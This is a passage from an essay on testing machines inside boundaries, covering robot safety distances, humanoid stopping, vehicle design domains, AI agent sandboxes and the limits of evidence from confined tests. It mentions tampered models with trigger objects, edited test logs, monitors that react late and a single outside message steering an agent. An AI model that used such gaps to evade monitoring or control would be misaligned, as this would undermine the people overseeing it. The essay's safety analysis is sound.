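| **Total** | **1.19 m** | **1.61 m** |

A worn brake or a heavier casting could easily add those 0.2 seconds. The boundary then has to move outwards by 42 centimetres, even though the scanner and the factory layout haven't changed. The person accounts for 32 of those centimetres, because they keep walking while the robot brakes. If the scanner still uses the old distance of 1.19 metres, the allowances won't make up for the slower braking, because the person and the robot together now cover 1.31 metres before the robot stops.

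This example supports the engineers' view quite strongly, because it combines a fact about the machine and a fact about people into a distance that anyone can check with a tape measure. The distance is valid only for a particular load and state of repair, so ISO 10218-1 includes a method for measuring stopping time and distance at a third, two thirds and all of the robot's maximum speed, load and reach. Alternatively, robots can have safety functions meant to keep stopping time and distance within a set limit.

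A person's speed is harder to control. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) applies the formula to a small arm and assumes that people approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second, because the workspace is small. Using the paper's other values and assuming steady braking, the distance is about 0.35 metres, compared with about 0.53 metres at the usual 1.6 metres per second. The lower speed may well be right for people reaching across a table, but someone who trips and falls towards the robot would exceed it.

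Worst-case values also make robots stop when they don't need to. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, blame needless halts partly on the assumption that a person keeps moving at a constant speed. They propose also measuring the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and the robot will get while the robot stops. Another approach is to recalculate the safety distance continuously. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that surrounds each link of the arm with an imaginary sphere, which grows as the robot speeds up and is updated every tenth of a second. Production took 11% longer than it would have without any safety stops, a fairly modest delay.

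Himmelsbach and colleagues noticed that robots also stop for delivery vehicles, because the sensors can't tell a vehicle from a person. They suggest using thermal cameras to recognise people by their body heat, and letting vehicles come closer. The cameras detected a person up to four metres away, but clothes, helmets and masks weaken the heat signal. The original rule treated every object as a person, so it was safe without having to recognise people. Under the new rule, mistaking a person for a vehicle could cause an injury. Refinements like these generally make the robot more productive by adding another condition that somebody has to verify.

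### Collaborative applications, not collaborative robots

Manufacturers have long sold light, slow arms with rounded edges as "collaborative robots", or cobots. ISO dropped this term when it revised ISO 10218 in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The standard now refers to collaborative applications. An application includes the robot, its gripper, the objects it handles, the program for the task and any supporting machinery. It is collaborative if it shares a safeguarded space with a person for at least part of the work.

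A cobot holding a knife may satisfy every limit on force, but the blade will still cut anyone it touches. ISO makes the same point about loads, contrasting a small but dangerous one, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of tissues. The sensors that protect people may not belong to the robot either. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes separation monitoring as the job of external observer systems built into the cell. ISO therefore holds that only the application "can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application".

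The revision also absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification on people and robots working together. The separation formula is now in a mandatory annex, whereas the annex with the contact limits is informative. For power and force limiting, integrators must measure contact forces and pressures. A risk assessment must now consider 22 tasks, up from 10, ranging from commissioning to disposal. Hartmann and colleagues expect the extra measurement and paperwork to raise engineering costs even for simple installations, and possibly to discourage companies from using collaborative robots where they don't need them. On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive, so a manufacturer who follows them can now presume that a machine meets the legal requirements they cover.

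By assessing the whole application, ISO accepts much of the argument that a machine isn't safe or unsafe by itself. But it also limits the situations it has to consider, because *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* applies to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. This makes the numbers in the separation formula much easier to defend, since 1.6 metres per second is a sensible walking speed to assume for a factory worker but too slow for a running child. Even for factories, Part 2 acknowledges that nobody could list all the significant hazards of every possible application. The integrator has to find the ones that matter in a particular cell, so the list of conditions still depends on the integrator's judgement.

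The boundary now also depends on software. A technician can change a speed limit or the edge of a protective field by editing a setting, and an intruder on the factory network could do the same. The 2025 edition therefore requires a cyber threat assessment and uses checksums (short codes computed from the settings) to detect changes.

### Robots that fall over when they stop

All of this assumes that a robot is safe once it stops, and the simplest way to stop an ordinary arm is to cut the power. But a walking humanoid robot needs power to keep its balance. If the controller cuts the power, the robot falls, possibly onto the person whose arrival triggered the stop. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because the usual methods assume that a machine without power is harmless.

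One cell was built around a Unitree G1, a humanoid that carried a one-inch cube between two places along a conveyor. The workspace measured 3 metres by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across its open side. When someone crosses the curtain, a safety controller sends the robot a wireless message to stop walking and stand still. The robot also stands still if it stops receiving messages. Engineers can calculate the reliability of the light curtain and the safety controller by the usual methods, but they can't yet do so for the software that keeps the robot on its feet or the ordinary onboard computer that runs it.

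The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, partly because it may have to put a foot down first to avoid losing its balance. Ding and colleagues put the total worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres, more than the width of the workspace. Their total counts only 39 milliseconds for the wireless link, although the robot may wait up to 192 milliseconds for a message before it treats the link as lost. Using the longer time gives nearly 1.3 seconds, or about 2 metres of walking. The robot may be walking towards the curtain too, so the engineers have to restrict its route and speed.

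Ding and colleagues interrupted communication in four different ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable stand within 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but 12 successes out of 12 are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as one in five, and can't be compared with the few failures per billion hours that engineers calculate for contactors. The researchers describe their work as a feasibility study. They also mention a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely, but it gives a probability based on past data, which falls short of what certification currently requires.

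According to Ding and colleagues, there was no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids as of August 2026. ISO 10218 includes robot arms on mobile platforms but excludes the hazards of the platform's movement, so it could apply to a humanoid's arms in a factory but not to its walking. It doesn't apply to a humanoid in a shop or a home. For now, a company can keep a humanoid behind a fence, where it can fall without hurting anyone, but this gives up much of the reason for building a robot that can work in places designed for people.

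### Stating the conditions for a road

Developers of automated vehicles can state where and when a vehicle may drive itself, even though they can't fence off most roads. They call these conditions the vehicle's operational design domain. A taxi company might specify certain streets in one city, speeds up to 70 kilometres an hour, daylight or street lighting, and no snow. In the widely used classification from SAE International, an engineering standards body, a Level 4 vehicle drives itself within such a domain and handles its own failures there. A Level 5 vehicle would drive itself anywhere a human driver reasonably could.

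The conditions also depend on one another. Suppose a car travelling at 54 kilometres an hour can slow down by 7 metres per second every second on a dry road, but only by 4 on a wet one. Once the brakes are on, it needs about 16 metres to stop in the dry and 28 in the wet. To stop within 16 metres on the wet road, it would have to drive at about 41 kilometres an hour. The domain's speed limit should therefore be lower when it rains, for the same reason that a robot with slower brakes needs a larger protective field.

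Some of these conditions are easy to monitor. The car can compare its position with a map and reject a trip that would leave the permitted streets. Fog is harder to monitor because it thickens gradually and may impair the sensors that are supposed to detect it. The car also needs time to leave the road or hand control to a person, since, as with the humanoid, an abrupt stop may be dangerous. The developer therefore has to set the limit early enough for the car to do this while its sensors still work.

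An operational design domain gives regulators and passengers something definite to check, and it stops a company from using a good record on dry suburban streets as evidence about snowy mountain roads. But a taxi company has much less control over a street than a factory owner has over a robot cell. It can choose which streets and weather its cars drive in, but not whether a police officer waves a car through a red light. If the developer hasn't planned for that situation, the car may have no suitable response even though it is within its stated domain.

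### Permissions for software

The same approach works for AI agents, at least in outline. A language model by itself only produces text. Other software reads the text and carries out the requested actions, such as opening a file or sending a message. Engineers can put the boundary in that software, which can check each request against a list of permissions before acting on it. This check doesn't depend on how the model evaluates the request.

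In a typical sandbox, the agent works on a separate or simulated computer with copies of the files it needs, and its account can change only those copies. A filter outside the agent's control blocks all network connections except to approved addresses, and the system records every action and limits how long the agent can run. After the task, a person or another program inspects the results before they leave the sandbox, and the operator deletes the rest. Engineers usually forbid everything at first, then permit what the task requires, so that an oversight stops the agent from working rather than leaving it free to do harm.

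Permissions can also change during a task. For example, the system can stop an agent from posting to a website after the agent has opened a private file.

Stopping an agent takes time too. If an agent makes 20 requests a second, and a monitor needs three seconds to notice a problem and shut the agent down, the agent will have made 60 requests by then. This hardly matters if the requests edited a copy of a document, because the operator can restore the original. If they were payments or emails, the harm is already done. Monitoring is therefore enough for actions that someone can undo, but other actions need approval in advance.

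The reliability calculations for robot cells are harder to apply to software boundaries. Engineers know roughly how often brakes and contactors wear out, but a mistaken permission is present from the start and may go unnoticed for years, until an agent makes a request that nobody expected. A long period without incidents is therefore weaker evidence for a software boundary than for a mechanical one, especially when a more capable agent starts working inside it.

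## The view that safe performance belongs to the machine and its situation together

Engineers who specify a boundary assume they can list the conditions a machine depends on. Some philosophers, roboticists and social scientists doubt that anyone can complete that list. They think competence and safety belong to a machine and its situation together, so a test that removes the situation also removes part of what the testers wanted to measure. The classic arguments for this view concern machines as different as an airliner and a program that moved toy blocks, and they don't all have the same consequences for confinement.

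### A world of blocks

Between 1968 and 1970, Terry Winograd wrote a program called SHRDLU at MIT's AI laboratory. A person typed English sentences on a teletype, and the program answered and rearranged simulated toy objects on a screen, as Winograd's page *SHRDLU* describes. In examples from The Universe of Discourse's *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026), it could put the pyramid on the big red cube when asked, or name the colour of the biggest cylinder that was not on the table.

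In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd explains that SHRDLU combined a full grammatical analysis of each sentence with information about the rest of the conversation and the world. For example, "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean two things. If a blue pyramid is already standing on a block, the speaker probably wants it moved into the box. SHRDLU could choose between the meanings by checking where the pyramid was. Winograd believed that a computer couldn't handle language sensibly without understanding the subject of the conversation, and the blocks gave him a subject small enough to describe completely.

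Limiting the program to blocks also made serious errors unlikely, because each word had one meaning and SHRDLU had very little knowledge. In Floridi's terms, Winograd had built an envelope for a language program. Other researchers then built their own "micro-worlds", some of which simplified everyday situations.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued in *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981) that this work would fail because micro-worlds are not small pieces of the everyday world, and no number of them would add up to it. A builder can finish one room of a house and then start on the next. Buying a birthday present can't be separated from the rest of everyday life in that way, because it depends on what people know about shops, money, children and friendship, and each of these depends on other things.

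One of the examples Dreyfus (1998) gave in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* is a story that AI researchers used as a test. A girl wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday, and her friend objects that Jack already has one. To follow the story, a reader must know that people with a kite seldom want another. Dreyfus asked where a programmer should file this fact, since it doesn't seem to be about birthday parties, household objects or gifts. It also isn't true of things in general, because people who have marbles, cookies or dollar bills are usually glad of more, though someone might already have too many marbles. According to the lecture outline, Marvin Minsky of MIT once thought that about 100,000 facts would give a computer common sense, but a generation later he considered AI the hardest problem science had ever taken on.

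Researchers tried to manage such facts with "frames", data structures that describe what is normal in a kind of situation, such as a party. But a program has to recognise the situation to choose the right frame. In a later essay, Dreyfus recalled concluding that recognising the situation would require another frame, and so on without end.

We can state his argument as two premises and a conclusion:

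1. In a micro-world, the designer decides beforehand which few features could be relevant.
2. In everyday life nobody can decide this beforehand, because relevance depends on the situation, and recognising the situation already takes some sense of what is relevant.
3. So a program that succeeds in a micro-world has not solved a small part of the everyday problem, and joining micro-worlds together won't solve the rest.

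This answers the question about transfer. It has no bearing on containment and is no objection to a machine that never leaves its micro-world. Dreyfus's lecture describes micro-worlds as areas where a solution doesn't require common sense, and plenty of useful work, such as a dishwasher's, is like that.

The second premise is the questionable one. The regress of frames shows that a program can't choose every rule by following a further rule, but it doesn't rule out a mechanism that recognises situations, since people do so without an infinite supply of rules. Dreyfus would have agreed, because he thought that people don't recognise situations by following rules. His argument is therefore strongest against programs whose common sense consists of facts and rules that someone has written down. It held up well against those programs, and he could later say that the micro-worlds had led to no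 successful follow-ups.

### Robots in ordinary rooms

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, reached a similar view while working on how to get robots to move about. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he proposed giving up both engineered environments and the internal descriptions of the world that most AI programs reasoned about. Jordanous (2020) summarises his alternative as layers of reactive behaviour that operate independently. The bottom layer of such a robot might only steer away from obstacles. Once that works in an ordinary room, the builders add a layer that makes the robot wander, and later one that sends it towards distant places.

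Brooks objected to simplified worlds because he thought the hard part of acting intelligently was seeing what matters, and researchers do that themselves when they simplify a world. A researcher who gives a program a neat description of some blocks and their positions has already looked at the scene and decided that the shadows and the dust don't matter. If he was right, researchers can't learn from success in simplified worlds how to build a machine that works elsewhere. Brooks concluded that they should build complete machines and test them in real surroundings at every stage.

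Brooks's argument is also about transfer, but he draws a practical conclusion that Dreyfus did not, and it is hard to reconcile with containment. When a small, slow robot bumps into a chair in the corridor, its builders learn something and nobody is hurt, but it would be irresponsible to develop an automated lorry by driving an early version down the high street. Brooks's method therefore suits machines whose mistakes do little harm. Developers of other machines have to learn something from artificial surroundings first, even if he is right that what they learn there is unreliable.

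In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni replied that even a researcher who wants to study complete agents in real environments doesn't need a robot. Operating systems and databases are real environments for a program, and experiments in them take much less money, effort and expertise. I would call the blocks world artificial because Winograd made everything in it to suit his program, not merely because it was on a screen. A working database is also software, but nobody designs it to make an AI agent's task easier.

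For the same reason, a copy of a company's actual files is a much better test than a tidy folder that a tester invented.

### Two people and a photocopier

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied what happens when the situation includes a person who misunderstands the machine. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), she videotaped people using a large photocopier for the first time, with a computerised help system to guide them.

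The system asked what the user wanted to copy, selected a plan for the job, and displayed the instructions a few at a time. Sensors detected some of the results, such as a closed cover or a document in the tray, and each expected result brought up the next display. The program worked backwards from the last step until it found a condition that the user had not yet met, so it could skip anything already done.

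Suchman encouraged people to work in pairs so that they would tell each other what they thought was going on. Her transcripts had four columns: the users' actions that the machine couldn't detect, the actions it could detect, the effects the users could see, and the designers' reasons for those effects. The machine could detect only a very small part of what the users did.

In one session, two users wanted four copies of an unbound three-page document. The instructions were to put all the pages in the document handler, but they put in only the first, probably because older copiers took one page at a time. They pressed Start, and the machine made four copies of that page. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked. She took the display's message that the copies had been made as a yes, and replaced the first page with the second. The display then showed an instruction to remove the original.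 She thought she had just done that and waited for the machine to copy page two, but the program required her to remove that page.

No sensor had registered a problem, because one page in the handler met the program's condition just as three would have. Anyone who knew the copier and heard her question could have corrected her in a few seconds.

Another pair made the opposite mistake. They wanted five copies of a bound document, and the machine, as designed, first made a single unbound master from which to make the rest. They took the single copy for a failure and tried to correct a procedure that was going well.

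Suchman starts from the premise that a machine's response is appropriate only if it fits what the person is trying to do. People show this through their talk, their movements and the circumstances, and a few sensor readings capture very little of it. A machine that has only those readings will therefore sometimes treat a misunderstanding as a success. People in conversation notice and repair such misunderstandings together, so their competence lies partly in the exchange between them.

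This bears only indirectly on whether a boundary removes something that safety depends on, because a photocopier that makes the wrong copies hurts nobody. The same mistake with a machine that delivers drugs could be fatal. A laboratory test of the photocopier with trained operators wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would load all the pages every time.

An obvious fix is to have the copier count the pages. Suchman concedes in a footnote that a test for this particular case is easy to imagine, but says that other versions of the problem will be easier or harder to test for. A designer today could also add a microphone and a language model, which might well be able to interpret the question about "four of the first". The designer would then be answering her criticism of this copier by accepting her diagnosis, since the change gives the machine access to more of the situation. Her recordings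 show how such misunderstandings arise, but not how common they are.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe whole

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that safety is "a system property, not a component property". She works in a tradition called system safety, which aerospace engineers created in the 1950s for American intercontinental missiles, as she told MIT Press in an interview on MIT News.

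Her argument depends on separating safety from reliability. A reliable part does what its specification requires, whereas a safe system doesn't cause unacceptable harm. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes her conclusion that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A car that won't start is unreliable, but it is safe in the sense that it won't drive into anyone. A switch that cuts a walking humanoid's power whenever someone comes near may work every time and still cause harm, because the robot can fall on that person.

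In a set of slides, Leveson gives the example of the battery fires on the Boeing 787. Various electronics shut down, including the ventilation, so the aircraft could not redirect smoke out of the cabin. Shutting down equipment when a battery malfunctions may be reasonable, and clearing smoke from a cabin certainly is. All the software had met its requirements, so an engineer who checked each function against its own specification would have found nothing to correct, but the requirements were unsafe.

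Parts that each meet their specifications can interact in ways that no specification covers, and some of these interactions cause accidents. Good evidence about the parts therefore doesn't establish that the whole is safe. If a boundary separates a machine from the equipment and people it will work with, a test inside the boundary can't reveal how they interact. The boundary is also made of parts, so it can contribute to accidents in the same way. A gate that locks whenever the robot moves might reliably keep people out but trap a technician who is already inside.

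Leveson's argument is compatible with most of what safety engineers do. *Beyond Normal Accidents* recommends removing hazards where possible, reducing unnecessary complexity, decoupling parts and using interlocks. It accepts that people usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, but argues that thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of them.

This is a partial answer to Dreyfus. Engineers who want to keep smoke out of a cabin can start from the smoke and work backwards to the combinations of events that would cause it, so they don't need to list everything that might be relevant to a flight. They may still miss a combination, but their problem is much smaller than writing down common sense.

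It is less clear where the system ends. An aircraft's safety depends on its maintenance, which depends on the airline's budget, which depends on the price of fuel. If safety belongs to the whole system and the system includes all of this, no test could be large enough to cover it.

### How long a part can stand alone

Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, organisations and AI, offered a way to decide what a study can leave out. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he observed that many complex systems consist of groups whose parts interact strongly with each other and only weakly with parts of other groups. He called such systems nearly decomposable.

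Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, then after several hours the temperature is almost even within each room, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

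In a nearly decomposable system, each group of parts behaves almost independently of the others over a short period. Over a long period, it depends only on their aggregate behavior. To predict the temperature of a cubicle this afternoon, we need to know about the room it is in but can ignore the rest of the building. To predict it for the end of the week, we also need to know about the other rooms, but one thermometer in each is enough.

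This gives defenders of confinement a good reply. If a machine and its surroundings form a nearly decomposable system, what engineers learn inside a boundary will be approximately true outside it for a while. It addresses transfer, and also the worry about what the boundary removes, because the missing influences would have had little effect at first.

Some arithmetic shows how long "a while" might be. Suppose everything affecting a machine comes from inside the boundary at first, and outside influence then replaces the remaining inside influence at a rate of 1% an hour. The outside share, *s*, grows at the rate 0.01 × (1 − *s*), so after *t* hours *s* = 1 − e^(−0.01t). The table compares this with a slower and a faster leak.

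| Rate of leakage | After 1 hour | After 5 hours | After 24 hours | After 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% an hour | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| 1% an hour | 1.0% | 4.9% | 21% | 63% |
| 10% an hour | 9.5% | 39% | 91% | more than 99.9% |

A tester who can ignore an outside share of up to 5% has about five hours at 1% an hour, or about 51 hours at 0.1% an hour. A one-hour test would give almost equally good results in both cases, so the tester couldn't use it to judge how soon the result will go out of date.

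Some influences on a machine take longer to appear than others. A warehouse robot's joints heat up in much the same way whoever is working nearby, so a short test behind a fence is good evidence about overheating. But the staff may take weeks to get used to the robot, and may then start walking closer to it or stacking pallets differently. A short test behind the fence could not detect these changes.

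Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are extremely rare among all imaginable systems, although he thought them common in nature. He also noted that while the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other prices and some overall averages, consumption has strong links to most other parts of the economy, so economists have to treat it specially. People may have similarly strong links to a machine and its surroundings. A warehouse worker, for example, can move the load, block the route, change the settings and press the emergency stop. If so, treating the machine as separate from its surroundings is least accurate when the boundary leaves people out.

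Accidents raise a further difficulty because small causes can have large effects. *Simon on complexity* (2013) identifies this non-linearity as a problem for near-decomposability. In the building, heat passes through a wall gradually, so a slightly leaky wall makes only a slight difference. But someone could push a lit match through a small hole in the wall and burn the building down. Likewise, one message from outside might make up far less than 1% of what an AI agent reads in an hour and still change everything the agent does next. Simon's reply therefore works well for wear, heat and average output, where small causes have small effects, but much less well for harm that a single event can set off.

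### Dreyfus after broad training

Dreyfus was writing mainly about programs that followed rules and used facts that people had entered. He and his brother Stuart described two rival approaches dating from the early 1950s, one that aimed to have computers manipulate symbols representing the world and another that aimed to have them model the brain. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* says that after twenty years without a solution to the problem of common sense, some researchers, including Winograd, abandoned AI, while a new generation turned to neural networks.

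Today's language models are neural networks that learn from text on almost every subject people write about. Nobody gives them a list of the features that could be relevant. They have no trouble with Jack's kite, or with the marbles and cookies, so anyone who took Dreyfus to have shown that a computer could never follow such a story was wrong. How far this ability extends is still open to dispute. Schmid credits deep learning with human-level performance on some image and text tasks, and asks whether combining it with symbolic techniques, the older approach that Dreyfus criticised, will produce systems with common sense.

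Developers trained these models on an enormous record of everyday life, in which blocks, birthday parties and restaurants were already mixed together. They didn't build up to everyday life by combining micro-worlds, so the models' success doesn't vindicate that approach. Dreyfus's claim that micro-worlds wouldn't combine into everyday life has held up rather well.

His objection also remains stronger for robots, because text is a poor record of physical skill. People write a lot about washing up but rarely describe how hard to grip a wet glass.

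Test environments are still micro-worlds, even when the machines inside them have very broad training, and this is the most important point for confinement. A tester who builds a sandbox for an AI agent settles what could be relevant, just as Winograd did, by deciding which files exist, which tools work and who sends messages. If the agent's task is to free up disk space and every file in the sandbox belongs to the person who asked, the test can't show what the agent would do about a colleague's files. The agent may know that people object to losing their work, but the test can't show whether it would act on this knowledge before deleting them.

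The consequences of leaving something out have changed, however. SHRDLU could do nothing outside its world of blocks, so its narrow tests covered everything it could do, but a general-purpose model can act effectively in situations its testers never thought of.

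## The view that confinement gives limited evidence

A sandbox can't reproduce the whole world, but testing in one can still be useful. A car maker that crashes a new model into a concrete wall learns a lot about the seat belts, though nothing about the brakes. Singh and colleagues at Fujitsu similarly treat an AI sandbox as an experiment and ask which claims about the outside world its results can support.

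The argument begins with an imaginary robot whose software turns camera images and verbal instructions into movements. The software passes a large set of simulated tests but causes dangerous contact when it runs on a real arm. The simulated gripper may have given way more smoothly than a real one, or the simulator's clock may have hidden small delays. Someone may also have tampered with the model so that it misbehaves when it sees a particular object that the tests didn't include. Repeating the original tests wouldn't reveal these faults, so the builders would have to measure contact forces and delays and try objects that an attacker might use.

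### The eight parts of a sandbox

Singh and colleagues describe any sandbox by eight parts, written S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). In their example, the warehouse robot is on a test stand, and its real controller and gripper work with a computer model of the warehouse.

U is the system under test, here the controller. E is its environment, which combines the model warehouse with the real gripper and its load. B is the boundary, which consists of the guarded work area and the separated network. C covers everything the experimenters can vary, such as where the objects are and how late a command arrives. M is what they measure, including the force of each contact and the time of each command. I is how they can intervene, here through the safety relay. A is the record they keep, with the controller's version and the gripper's calibration. R is the residual risk, including untested combinations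 of delays and contact with people, which the stand doesn't represent.

The list catches omissions that a pass mark alone would not reveal. Without the calibration file, for example, a complete record of forces can't show that contact was safe, because nobody can tell how accurate the readings were. The scheme also separates what the experimenters could have varied from what they did vary. If they can put the objects in 200 arrangements and choose among 50 delays, there are 10,000 combinations, and 500 different tests cover only 5% of them. The scheme's weak point is that R, like a safety engineer's list of conditions, contains only what somebody has thought of.

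### Six assumptions between the test and the claim

Under this scheme, a careful test report states that the system had a certain property in the cases the experimenters ran. It also gives the measurements, interventions and assumptions behind the result, and how uncertain the result is. A claim about deployment goes further and depends on six kinds of assumption.

Fidelity means that the sandbox reproduces whatever the claim depends on. A claim about safe handling depends on contact forces and communication delays, but probably not on the colour of the warehouse walls. Coverage is the range of events and kinds of attacker that the tests included. Observability means that the instruments could detect what mattered. If they missed a brief spike in force, the record would show no problem even though the robot had hit something hard.

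Containment limits the harm the system can do during the test. Applying the results to the place of use requires a reason to expect them to hold there. Governance rules determine who may review the test record and how the record factors into the decision to deploy.

Containment is on the list because a faulty boundary can spoil the evidence as well as let harm out. Singh and colleagues point out that a connection used to monitor a real plant may also let a false command through or feed false readings into the test. Someone could also get a dangerous robot approved by editing the test log, without tampering with the robot itself.

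When testers write down their assumptions, critics know what they have to disprove, though the assumptions may still be false. If a robot collides with something only when its software responds late, critics can point to the assumption about timing without rejecting the whole test.

### A claim is as strong as its weakest necessary evidence

Singh and colleagues compare sandboxes by grading fifteen kinds of evidence, such as timing, network realism and whether someone else could rerun the experiment. "Strong" evidence consists of documented measurements that others can review. "Moderate" evidence is documented and plausible but not fully validated. "Weak" evidence is partial or indirect, and "Absent" means there is none. They avoid numerical scores, which would suggest more precision than the evidence usually has.

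They then apply this rule:

L(D) = min e(d), for every d in Rel(D)

D is the claim about deployment. Rel(D) is the set of kinds of evidence where a failure in any one would invalidate the claim. Each kind d has a grade e(d), which is Absent if the public evidence is too thin to grade. L(D) is the highest grade the claim can receive.

In one case, a company wants to use a robot arm alongside people. The arm's software has a high success rate in a simulator, and the company has also compared simulated tasks with matching real ones. The grades are as follows.

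| Evidence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record of what happened | Strong | The simulator saves its full state |
| Control over test conditions | Strong | Experimenters can script and vary them |
| Number of tests | Strong | Many simulations run at once |
| Transfer of ordinary tasks | Moderate | The company compared real and simulated tasks |
| Contact forces and the arm's response | Weak | Nobody has validated them |
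| Timing | Weak | Nobody has validated delays under a realistic load |
| Attacks and faults | Weak | The tests left out trigger objects and false depth readings |

The claim that the arm is safe around people is therefore Weak. Running ten times as many simulations would not change this rating, because it would only improve evidence that is already Strong. If the company measured the delays properly and raised timing to Strong, the claim would still be Weak because of contact forces and attacks. Raising all three to Strong would make the claim Moderate, since transfer is only Moderate. The existing tests do support a narrower claim about how well the software performs ordinary tasks under the conditions of the comparison.

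The company could also add a separate device that limits the arm's force whatever the software requests. The safety claim would then depend mainly on that device, and the company might no longer need to show that the software's vision works well. But it would need evidence that the device works, and if the device relies on the same camera as the software, one fault could cause both to fail.

The other three cases have different flaws. In the first, a driving program does well in CARLA, a driving simulator, and someone concludes that it is safe on city streets. This claim is Weak because nobody has measured the timing on the car's hardware or compared the results with real driving. In the second, a program detects cyberattacks on SWaT, a physical testbed for water-plant controls. SWaT has real controllers and instruments, so it provides good evidence about its own equipment. But another plant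 may have a different layout and face different attackers, so the claim that the detector would protect it is also Weak, even though the testbed is physical.

The claim that an AI agent can safely use real accounts receives the lowest grade, Absent. WebArena and ToolSandbox let agents use copies of websites and software tools. An agent might complete nearly every task there, but this is no evidence that permissions would restrain it if it had access to real accounts.

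Singh and colleagues also graded eleven families of sandbox against the claims people would most like to make about deployment. They rated none Strong on realistic sensing, realistic physical response or transfer to the real world. Many of the sandboxes still give excellent evidence for narrower claims.

### What each stage of testing exposes

Developers can move a system through a series of tests, each of which drops a simplification made by the one before. For the warehouse robot, an offline benchmark might score the software on recorded camera images. This gives an error rate, but the software's answers do not affect the next image. In a simulation, a robot that knocks over a box then has to deal with the fallen box, so the test can reveal mistakes that build on one another, although the simulator's physics may be wrong.

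The developers can then connect the simulated warehouse to the software they intend to release. This is called software-in-the-loop testing, and it exposes faults in how programs work together, but the software may now be able to reach real network services. Hardware-in-the-loop testing, as on the robot's test stand, adds real devices. It shows how quickly they respond and what they do when something fails, but a mistake can now break equipment.

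The emergency stop needs particular care now that commands move a motor instead of a picture. If the stop command waits in the same queue as other commands, a blocked queue also blocks the stop. The stand therefore needs a physical stop that works independently of the robot's software.

A supervised field trial puts the robot in real operating conditions while still limiting what it may do. The trial produces records of incidents and human interventions, but it can also injure someone or expose private data. Monitoring after release doesn't rely on conditions staying as they were during testing. It might show that staff have started stacking pallets differently, though this helps only if someone acts on it in time.

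Earlier and later stages of testing provide different kinds of evidence. A simulator can repeat a rare failure a thousand times, whereas a field trial may produce it once and fail to record the data that would explain it. But simulations alone can't establish how fast a physical relay opens. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a later stage, limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

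### Regulatory sandboxes and real-world trials

People sometimes mistake a regulatory sandbox, which provides supervision, for technical isolation. CSIRO's *RAI Sandbox*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, is about isolating software, but one of the known uses it lists is a regulatory sandbox in which Norway's data protection agency gives organisations free guidance on personal data, without isolating any software.

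The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, alone or jointly. According to Singh and colleagues, a company's sandbox plan must cover the scope of the trial, its use of data, supervision, risk controls and how the trial will end. The company then receives documents such as an exit report.

Taking part in a trial proves nothing technical, because the trial documents record a process. They may show that an authority accepted the plan and supervised the trial, but finding out whether a robot grips too hard requires measurement. A company could follow the plan exactly and still test the wrong thing. An exit report that leaves out failed tests can also mislead, even if every result in it is genuine. Conversely, engineers may run a good experiment that an assessor can't use because they didn't record the configuration.

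The Act uses a separate procedure, conformity assessment, to decide whether a high-risk system meets its requirements. As under the Machinery Directive, a company can rely on officially listed standards only for the requirements they cover. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

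Article 60 of the Act also lets companies test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a regulatory sandbox, under a plan the authorities have approved. Participants must normally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. These protections are sensible, but they limit what the trial can show. Participants who know the system is on trial may watch it more closely than other people would. If the company can reverse or disregard every output, the trial also gives little evidence about irreversible harm.

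Singh and colleagues worry that national authorities will ask for different evidence and that companies will apply wherever the demands are lowest. They present this as a possibility that needs study, and note that the Act contains provisions for coordination. They suggest a common minimum set of evidence, so that two authorities could examine the same experiment even if they applied different legal tests.

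### Isolation as one argument in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The AI developer Anthropic uses a definition from the UK AI Safety Institute, which also refers to "a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a model in a sandbox therefore doesn't cover the same model once it has access to a real email account.

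Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Cases* how a developer might build a safety case for advanced AI. The developer first states the decision it wants to make and describes the whole system, including the people and ordinary software around the AI. It then lists the outcomes it must prevent and justifies its assumptions about the setting. Finally, it divides the system into parts and assesses the risk from each part alone and from the parts together. Assessing them together takes account of Leveson's point that reliable parts can form an unsafe system.

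Clymer and colleagues distinguish four arguments that a developer might use:

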